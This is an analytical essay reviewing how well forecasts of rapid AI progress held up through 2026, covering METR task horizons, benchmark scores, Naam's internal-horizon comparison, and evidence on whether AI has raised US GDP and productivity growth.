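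Even the most aggressive version of their August model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November. They concluded that the model had been wrong and looked for the reason. But when a model gives such low odds to a measurement with wide error bars, that should also lower confidence in the measurement. A true speed-up of 1.3 times would have been far more likely under the model, and METR had said that it would not be surprised by one.

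Some people who share their worries are more cautious about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He still thinks anyone who gives superintelligence that year a negligible chance is making a clear mistake.

The broader milestone matters much more for the economy. An AI that excels at AI research might still be poor at running a sales team, because improving at that could require data from outside the laboratory. Tadepalli notes that METR studied only the automation of AI research and has no evidence on whether this automation leads to general superiority. Someone could therefore accept all of METR's report and still doubt that mass job loss would follow soon.

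### What would count against this view

Several people who expect a threshold have said what evidence, besides flat statistics, would count against their view. Most of it concerns what happens inside AI companies.

Greenblatt would revise his forecast of when large effects will arrive based on measurements of how much AI speeds up AI researchers. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he writes that he would expect these effects much sooner if the speed-up proved much higher than he thought. He guesses that some people at Anthropic would expect them later if it proved significantly lower than they believe.

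The AI Futures Project watches similar signs. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) tracks AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. For the speedup, they take the excess over normal speed (1.5 times counts as 0.5), estimate how long it takes to double, and extend the trend until a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. If the excess stopped doubling, their forecast date would move later. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), they said they would update "in both directions", although all three of their updates described here moved towards earlier dates. They have also graded the dated predictions in the *AI 2027* scenario against events.

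These are fair tests, but they are hard to carry out. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, AI made software developers take 19% longer on their tasks. When METR tried again, it cut the pay and attracted a different mix of developers. Some of them ran several agents at once, which made their hours hard to measure. METR (2026) thinks developers probably do work faster with AI now, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster. METR's tests of the models themselves are also becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. A disappointing result would therefore leave people who expect large effects some room to blame the measurement.

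The forecasts are easier to check. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, the AI Futures Project's central forecast will have failed. Mowshowitz has said that it would be surprising, but not shocking, to see nothing close to such a researcher by the end of 2028. Both assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a pause would leave them untested.

theahura's argument about jobs has no deadline, but the proposed method for closing gaps is testable. If AI companies recorded thousands of people doing a job, trained on the recordings and still could not automate it, that would count against the premise that AI will learn to do everything.

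*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, also defined a threefold acceleration in AI progress and asked about signs of wider upheaval afterwards, such as an unprecedented rise in the world's energy use. If such an acceleration happened and no such signs appeared for years, that would count against the view that economic change follows quickly. It would count more heavily if the company behind the acceleration had a superhuman AI researcher but its models remained mediocre at most other work.

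## Whether forecasts of rapid AI progress came true

Most people who made numerical forecasts of AI progress over the past two years underestimated it. In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of results with the expectations of superforecasters, AI researchers and company leaders, and with his own. Only the company leaders had been too optimistic, and only slightly. When they promised something within six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

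### Test scores

Todd made some of his forecasts in August 2025 for the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel. He expected faster progress than most of the panel did, but still greatly underestimated it on two tests. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, he expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

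Other errors were smaller, but most were also underestimates. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd forecast $225 billion, which may prove too high.

The timing of Todd's review makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. He was writing in October about forecasts that mostly fall due in December, and although a forecast proves too low as soon as AI passes it, overestimates can't be confirmed until the deadline. Still, a test score more than double the forecast, a year early, is too large a miss for timing to explain.

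Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace of progress since 2024 would last, so he often made forecasts between the fast trend and the slow one, but the fast one continued. He also misread low scores. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, and models can nearly solve a test that looked hopeless a couple of years earlier.

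A group of enthusiasts did better. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast that year's results, and 421 answered. Epoch AI scored the answers in a joint post with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents came through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three quarters claimed some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. These respondents fit Hanania's phrase about people who forecast rapid improvement as well as anyone does.

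| Test | What it measures | Starting score, including OpenAI's o3 model | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in Python software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
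| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right twice, somewhat too high once and too low twice. Respondents expected a higher FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 than Todd, writing months later, expected at the end of 2026.

The respondents' accuracy is limited evidence for their longer-range beliefs. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the test scores about as well as those who expected them later. A person can forecast next year's scores perfectly and still be badly wrong about their consequences. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench has clean tasks and quick feedback, unlike research on a codebase with millions of lines.

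Older forecasts also leaned towards caution. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of its 2022 tournament on existential risk, found that respondents had underestimated AI's scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, with superforecasters underestimating them most. Open Philanthropy published an analysis based on a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, which also found that forecasters had underestimated test scores. But they had overestimated progress on other measures, including, to a lesser extent, economic ones. Hanania describes roughly the same pattern for 2026.

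### Mathematics

The clearest gains of 2026 were in mathematics, where almost nobody had expected them. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, in about 2054.

AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. He had given a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027, because he thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new insights.

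By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes OpenAI's 6 October release, which included formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who had predicted such progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

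So the first half of Hanania's claim is true for test scores and mathematics, and if anything too weak. But a computer can often check whether a mathematical proof is right. Most paid work is harder to judge, and the forecasters' record there is more open to dispute.

### How METR measures the length of tasks

Many forecasts of rapid progress rely on a measure called the task horizon. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because it was unclear what AI models' test scores meant in practice. They timed human experts on software and machine-learning tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% horizon is how long human experts take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's o3, it was about 110 minutes.

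METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, of the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t))

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the data. The larger b is, the faster success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the t at which a = b·log₂ t. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is where a − b·log₂ t equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. It therefore lies 1.39/b doublings below the 50% horizon. If b is 0.7, that is two doublings, and a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of two and a half.

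A ten-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, measured by how long they take people. It doesn't mean that the AI runs for ten hours or that it can stand in for an employee for a day.

Forecasters have also underestimated progress on this measure. Most of the forecasters Todd looked at expected an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and AI reached that in April. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her median forecast from 14 January, which was that the 50% horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

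However, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks and had only estimated how long a person would need for many of them. It says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks, so claims about horizons of days or weeks are extrapolations.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with each doubling of the time a task takes humans. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes part of the early rise in horizons look more impressive than it was. Recent figures are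 less affected, because difficulty rises fairly evenly outside that range.

### AI agents on real research tasks

AI companies have begun to publish how well their agents do work that staff need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers the coding agents that its researchers use. Among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

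The success of OpenAI's coding agents depended heavily on the task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed complained about "AI slop" and the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that humans would remain better than AI at coming up with ideas.

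OpenAI's researchers clearly find the agents worth using. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. But OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, and an agent can run all night without producing anything of value.

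The success rates are estimates, too. In an earlier report with the same main title, dated 6 September, OpenAI says it used an AI system to judge whether each task had succeeded and how long a person would have needed. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. It found that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

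### Naam's comparison

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist with a good early record on solar power and batteries, thinks these data show that the best-known forecasts are badly wrong. He had already set out his doubts about self-improving AI in September, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026). Two months later, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task horizons that forecasters infer from tests with those inside OpenAI and Google. The comparison works like this:

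1. Take a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests, and convert it into the 80% horizon that METR's chart would imply.
2. Estimate from a company's internal data how long a task can be before its agents' success rate falls below 80%.
3. Divide the first figure by the second.

For the same models, the horizon inferred from tests was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* were 111 and 114 times too long, respectively. When Naam used the best model from any company on 1 September, the inferred horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

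Naam's estimate of a twelve-minute 80% horizon is consistent with agents completing nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks, because their success rate changes slowly with task length. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two October figures, with the bands placed at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon of roughly two hours and 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, close to Naam's estimate. The agents fail at a fair number of short tasks, so the horizon is much shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%.

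The same rough calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. Over seven months, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, which is close to the four-month doubling on METR's plot. The 80% horizon barely changed. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on two data points per month, and The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may have got better at choosing what to delegate. But the calculation agrees with Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

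This difference matters for Hanania's argument because it means AI could become much more useful to skilled people without replacing many of them. A researcher who can quickly tell whether the agent's work is good can discard the failures, and so gains a lot from a longer 50% horizon. A firm that wants to run a process unsupervised needs a success rate of at least 80%, and usually far higher.

### How far the objections go

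One of the three objections Naam addresses in his addendum is that ECI may be the wrong measure to convert. Little data supports any conversion beyond 16 hours, so the 26.7-hour figure is uncertain. The ratios of 33 and 41 are less affected, since they imply test horizons of only six or seven hours if the internal figures are the same ones. Those horizons are also close to the six hours that Todd forecast for the end of 2026.

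Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. nostalgebraist reads the ECI data as showing that Anthropic has recently improved faster than OpenAI and taken the lead. This would explain why Naam's ratio for OpenAI rises from 33 to 133 when he switches from OpenAI's own models to the best from anyone. That roughly fourfold increase comes from comparing different models rather than from tests being easier than work. The objection doesn't affect the ratio of 33, which uses only OpenAI's models.

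Anthropic could help by publishing comparable data, as Naam urges, but the data it has published is hard to compare. The Rundown AI reports that, on Anthropic's index, the share of research and development that Claude led rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings.

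The last objection is that some requests may be impossible. METR knows that people can do the tasks it sets, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix something that has no fix, or to find an effect that isn't there. No agent could reach 80% on a list with enough of those requests. If a fifth of OpenAI's requests were impossible at every length, the October figures would give an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes on the rest, instead of 16. That correction is big, but it is less than threefold, and Naam's smallest ratio is 33.

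METR and OpenAI also measure human working time differently. An OpenAI engineer who knows the code might need an hour for a task that would take an equally skilled outsider a day. If METR's human times are closer to an outsider's and OpenAI's to an insider's, the same AI will have a longer horizon on METR's scale. This could explain much of the gap, though probably not all of it.

METR's latest results partly support Naam. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that needed judgement. When METR had models design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor have long stressed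 the gap between tests and useful work, and Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised.

Naam's evidence shows that a test horizon is a poor guide to how long a task one can delegate without supervision, but not that progress has been slow. At a doubling every four months, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so work inside the companies would be some 20 months behind the tests. If the lag stays at 20 months, the forecasters are right about the direction of progress but expected it too soon. If the lag keeps growing, as Naam believes, test scores will become a worse guide to the economy. A few more reports like OpenAI's, preferably with a fixed set of tasks, should settle whether it is growing.

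### What forecasters expected of the economy in 2026

Todd says he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by this date, so the lack of them doesn't count against their record. He had written that "most of the economy will probably continue pretty much as normal for a while."

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a bolder forecast, but its scenario for 2026 is surprisingly modest, with no growth explosion or mass unemployment. In its section on late 2026, titled "AI Takes Some Jobs", AI has started to take jobs but has also created new ones. The market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, while people who can manage teams of AIs are "making a killing". The stock market has risen 30% over the year, and 10,000 people join an anti-AI protest in Washington. Even the US defence department, which wants the technology, adopts it slowly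 because of its procurement rules.

The scenario's sales forecast was also too low. It put the leading AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Todd cites the AI Futures Project's own estimate that events overall have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. That estimate is compatible with Naam's ratio of 111 because a modest delay on a steep exponential curve leaves a very large gap between the curve and reality on any given day. Much of the 70–90% figure also comes from tests and revenue, while Naam looks at reliability on real tasks.

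The AI Digest's respondents also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI calculates that respondents who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $19.2 billion if they had been given the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold from that figure.

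Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI largely agrees, with the possible exception of revenue, which has grown faster than either side expected. But revenue of $100 billion a year is only about a third of 1% of the roughly $30 trillion US economy, and some of it comes from other countries, so it can exceed every forecast and still be too small to raise GDP growth much.

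Forecasters have done worse at predicting society's reaction to AI. The AI Digest asked what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The median forecast was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%. Some who forecast much higher figures expected job losses and safety worries to draw the public's attention.

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 looks like" has a similar split. More than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted that models would reason step by step, that training runs would cost $100 million and that the US would restrict exports of AI chips. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo conceded this in a conversation with one of the two. Though only one essay, it is a good reason to trust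 his forecasts of AI's abilities more than his forecasts of what people will do with them.

Some company leaders, especially Amodei, warned of large effects on jobs within a few years. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, sees no significant impact on the US labour market.

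The harder test of *AI 2027*'s forecasts is still to come. *AI 2027* bases its account of 2025 and 2026 largely on extending existing trends in computing power, methods and test scores, and presents what follows as much less certain. In its scenario, AI's effects on the world "really start to compound in 2027".

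## Whether AI has raised economic growth

The US economy has not grown unusually fast since capable AI arrived. In the third quarter of 2026, output was about 2.3% higher than a year earlier. The economy has grown by roughly 2.5% a year over the past ten years and about 3% a year since the late 1940s. Hanania is right that transformative growth has not appeared. It is harder to tell whether AI has added a few tenths of a percentage point, because an effect that small is no bigger than the errors in the figures.

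### One strong quarter

Growth looks much better in the latest quarter alone. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, according to *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that calculates US GDP. The table compares BEA's first estimate for each of the last four quarters, from the releases on its *GDP Price Index* page (2026), with its latest estimate.

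| Quarter | First estimate (annual rate) | Latest estimate (annual rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| First quarter 2026 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Second quarter 2026 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Third quarter 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% |

Compounding the latest estimates gives the 2.3% growth over the year.

An annual rate is how much the economy would grow if it kept up the same pace for four quarters. IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) puts actual growth in the third quarter at 1.1%. Quoting growth as an annual rate makes any error about four times as large, so BEA's revision from 3.4% to 4.3% changed the estimated level of output by only about 0.2%.

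Growth also varies widely from quarter to quarter. A chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows revised growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. Anyone who had declared an AI boom in the summer of 2025 would have had to retract the claim by winter. But the fourth-quarter figure was itself misleading, because the federal government was shut down for part of October and November. BEA estimated that output in the District of Columbia shrank at an annual rate of 8.3%. Some of the growth in 2026 may be a recovery from the shutdown.

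The third quarter of 2026 does seem to have been strong. BEA also adds up everyone's income, which should in principle equal the value of what they produce, and by that measure the economy grew at 4.4%. But there is little sign that the pace is lasting. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn 2026) cites a running estimate of 2.9% for the fourth quarter. If that proves right, growth over the four quarters of 2026 will be about 3%, which would be good, but the US has had many such years without AI.

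Even a full year at 4.3% would fall short of the 5.4% in Anthropic's "substantial" scenario.

### Growth from building AI

Companies can raise GDP by building data centres before anyone does anything useful with them. Brown attributes the upward revision partly to business investment driven by the AI buildout. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that, in BEA's first estimates for the quarter, investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% and software investment at 9.6%. This growth is weak evidence about whether AI makes anyone more productive, since building casinos could raise GDP by the same amount.

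The boost is also smaller than the spending suggests, because much of the equipment comes from abroad. Many of the processors and memory chips for data centres come from Asia, and factories in Asia and Mexico assemble a good share of the servers. When a US company buys a chip from Taiwan, the purchase counts as investment, but BEA subtracts the same amount as an import because the chip wasn't made in the US, so the two cancel out. According to 牛 (2026), in *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*, trade took 3.21 percentage points off third-quarter growth, about 2.6 of them through higher imports.

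Suppose companies invest an extra $200 billion in AI and spend 60% of it on imports. The other 40%, or $80 billion, pays for things made in the US. In a $31 trillion economy, that $80 billion adds about 0.26% to GDP.

AI investment adds to growth only in years when it rises. If companies keep spending at the new level the next year, GDP stays 0.26% higher, but AI investment adds nothing further to growth. To add another 0.26 points, they would have to raise spending by another $200 billion. At that rate, raising growth from 2.4% to the 15.4% in Anthropic's extreme scenario would take about $10 trillion of extra investment in a single year, or a third of the economy. So a building boom can produce a few years of faster growth, but double-digit growth would have to come from the work AI does.

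The example also assumes that the builders would otherwise have produced nothing. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026) objects to people who subtract data-centre construction from GDP and conclude that growth would have been far lower without it. The electricians, concrete and capital would mostly have gone to other projects. If these resources would have produced $60 billion of other things, the net gain in the example falls from $80 billion to $20 billion, or about 0.06% of GDP. If they would have been just as productive elsewhere, the gain is zero.

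A good part of the AI boom probably displaced other work in 2026. Rainey reports that home building fell at a rate of 3.3% and says that data centres displaced it, though 牛 points to high interest rates, which would have hurt housing anyway. Consumer prices in October were 3.8% higher than a year earlier, and employers had 7.5 million unfilled jobs in September. Both suggest that the economy had little idle labour, though expensive fuel was also pushing prices up.

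The subtraction that Yglesias criticises can also understate AI's contribution. Rising share prices have made wealthy households richer, and these households are reportedly driving the growth in consumer spending. Some of that spending would not have happened without the AI boom. AI's net effect on growth could plausibly range from almost nothing to a few tenths of a percentage point a year.

Growth from building AI is easier to see in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Its economy grew by more than 7% in 2025 as exports of chips and servers surged. The euro area, where firms can buy the same AI models but make much less of the hardware, grew by about 1.5%. The two economies differ in many other ways, but if using AI already raised growth a lot, Europe should have seen some of that growth.

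### Growth from using AI

If AI helps people get more done, labour productivity should rise. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measures it for nonfarm businesses, which produce about three quarters of GDP. Most of the figures below come from BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published in September. The average since late 2019 comes from Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), which covers the next release. The latest yearly figure comes from BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

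| Period | Growth in labour productivity, per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.1% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter 2025 to third quarter 2026 | 2.1% |

Productivity is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, but only at about its average rate since the Second World War. In the third quarter of 2026 it rose at an annual rate of 3.6%, because businesses' output grew 3.7% while hours worked barely changed. BLS published that figure on 5 November, before BEA raised its estimate of GDP. If the whole revision came from nonfarm businesses' output, productivity grew by about 2.4% over the year instead of 2.1%.

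AI is unlikely to have caused most of the improvement on the 2010s, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, three years into the faster period. Productivity grew by 3% in 2024, but on the survey figures that Narayanan and Kapoor used, generative AI could not have raised its level by as much as 1% by then. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, the US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI. They did most of their analysis in June, so it does not cover the strong third quarter. They also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, which would explain a small effect.

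In an interview in 冯 (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, says that AI may have contributed a total of about half a percentage point to growth since 2019. Productivity has risen by about 15% over that time, so AI would account for roughly a thirtieth of that rise. Furman thinks AI still affects the economy mainly through demand, as companies spend on data centres, though he sees its effect on what the economy can produce getting stronger.

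Some of the rise in labour productivity may also come from having more equipment. Economists split it up like this:

growth in labour productivity ≈ growth in total factor productivity + α × growth in capital per hour worked

Here α is capital's share of income, and total factor productivity growth is the part of growth that does not come from extra labour or capital. Suppose α is 0.4 and businesses have 5% more capital per hour worked. If labour productivity grew by 2.1%, the extra capital accounts for 2 points of that growth, leaving only 0.1 points for better technology and ways of working. An investment boom can therefore raise labour productivity even if firms are no better at using what they buy.

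Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, did this kind of calculation and told the same reporter that total factor productivity did not drive the gains of 2024 and 2025. He found that it fell in early 2026, meaning that the same workers with the same equipment produced less. That result may not hold, because he spoke in July and BLS has since raised its estimate of second-quarter productivity growth from 1.4% to 2.1%. The revision does not affect his explanation of 2024 and 2025.

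The evidence is better for the industries that adopted AI early, where the first signs should appear under the weaker version of Hanania's premise. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that productivity in the information sector, which includes software and internet companies, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics similarly noted that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. He thinks the earlier job cuts probably corrected overhiring during the pandemic, but he takes continued cuts during a boom to mean that AI is contributing a lot to productivity.

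This is some evidence that something has changed, but the gains may not come from using AI, because the same industries also sell it. A cloud company that rents out more data centres brings in more revenue with few extra staff, so its output per hour rises even if its employees work no differently. The sector is also too small to have much effect on national productivity growth. If an industry producing 5% of output raised its productivity growth by five percentage points, it would add only about a quarter of a percentage point to the national rate.

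Researchers at the St. Louis Fed went through 490,000 earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors (Lichtenberg, *Fed study*, 2026). The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that firms increasingly mention AI when they talk about productivity, although its effects are not clear in national data. Because executives have an obvious reason to impress investors, these mentions are weak evidence that AI has made their firms more productive, but decent evidence that the firms are trying to use it for that purpose.

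### The productivity J-curve

Measured productivity may stagnate or dip while firms invest in a new technology, then rise. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson is the best-known advocate of this idea, called the productivity J-curve.

A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. In the first year it adopts AI, and ten workers stop production work to redesign its processes. The firm makes 90 units, so output per worker falls by 10%. In the second year everyone returns to production, the new methods work, and the firm makes 115 units. Output per worker is now 15% higher than before it adopted AI and 28% higher than in the first year.

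The figures for both years are misleading. In the first year, the ten workers produced a better way of running the firm, which is valuable, but statisticians do not count it as output. The 28% jump in the second year comes partly from that uncounted work.

Furman's description of US companies fits this pattern. Some have hired people to learn how to use AI, which raises their hours but not yet their output. Most have not adopted it on any scale. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and are getting large gains.

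In February 2026, Brynjolfsson argued that the upturn in productivity had begun, as Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. BLS had just cut its estimate of 2025 job gains from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters were tracking fourth-quarter economic growth of 3.7%. Strong output growth with few added jobs implies higher productivity, and Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the 1.4% average of the previous decade. He wrote that the US was moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase", but that it would take several more periods of sustained growth to confirm the trend.

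The job revision matters less than the output figure. The US has nearly 160 million payroll jobs, so removing 403,000 of them raises output per worker by only about a quarter of a percent. Most of the 2.7% therefore depended on GDP, which turned out to be weaker. Five days after Ma's article, BEA put fourth-quarter growth at 1.4%, and it has since cut this to 0.2%.

BLS first reported that productivity was 2.8% higher in the fourth quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, very close to Brynjolfsson's estimate, and that average productivity was 2.2% higher in 2025 than in 2024. By September it had lowered these figures to 2.5% and 2.1%.

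Those numbers are respectable, but they do not look like an upturn. Productivity grew by 3% in 2024, so growth slowed in 2025, when the gains were supposed to start. In the first quarter of 2026 productivity was 2.9% higher than a year earlier, but the comparison was flattering because productivity had fallen at the beginning of 2025. The latest figure is 2.1%. Brynjolfsson asked for several periods of sustained growth, and there has been one strong quarter so far.

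Brynjolfsson could cite productivity growth at large companies, but it has accelerated slightly at most. Productivity at corporations outside finance rose by 3.1% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, faster than in business as a whole, after growing by 2.8% in 2024.

The day before the article about Brynjolfsson, Ma reported the opposite view in *AI is everywhere except in the data* (Ma, 2026). Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, found no sign of AI in the data on employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of big companies outside the seven technology giants. He was adapting a remark that the economist Robert Solow made about computers in the 1980s. Slok wrote that maybe there was a J-curve, then added "Maybe not".

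Slok's claim is also partly out of date, mostly because of the data centre building boom. AI now stands out in the investment figures, and Carollo and colleagues find that it has raised the prices of memory chips and other things that data centres need. His claim about productivity has held up better, because an effect of AI is still hard to find in the national data outside the information sector.

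Slok concluded that after three years of ChatGPT without visible effects, AI would probably help workers in some industries and not replace workers in every industry. That may be right, but he assumes, as Hanania does, that the effects would have appeared by now. The J-curve theory could explain a delay, but it fits both flat and rising productivity unless somebody specifies how long the flat period lasts.

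Data on individual firms would test the J-curve better than national data. If the J-curve is right, firms that adopted AI early and reorganised should already be becoming more productive than similar firms that did not, regardless of the national average. Furman's 10%, a rough guess from an interview, may reflect the start of this gap. If the early adopters of 2024 are still no more productive than their rivals in 2028, it will be hard to attribute the delay to investment.

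### What GDP leaves out

People might be getting more from AI than GDP measures. GDP counts goods and services mostly at the price people pay, and most chatbot users pay nothing. Slok notes that competition has pushed the price of AI towards zero for users. If somebody asks a free chatbot to check a contract instead of paying an adviser $100, GDP falls by $100, even if the advice is just as good.

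Economists can estimate the missing value by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a service for a month. Suppose 150 million Americans would each want $100 a month to give up free AI. That comes to $180 billion a year, or about 0.6% of GDP. Spread over the nearly four years since ChatGPT appeared, it would add about 0.15 percentage points a year to growth. These assumptions are meant to be generous, but the result is still small next to the growth that Amodei or Aschenbrenner expects.

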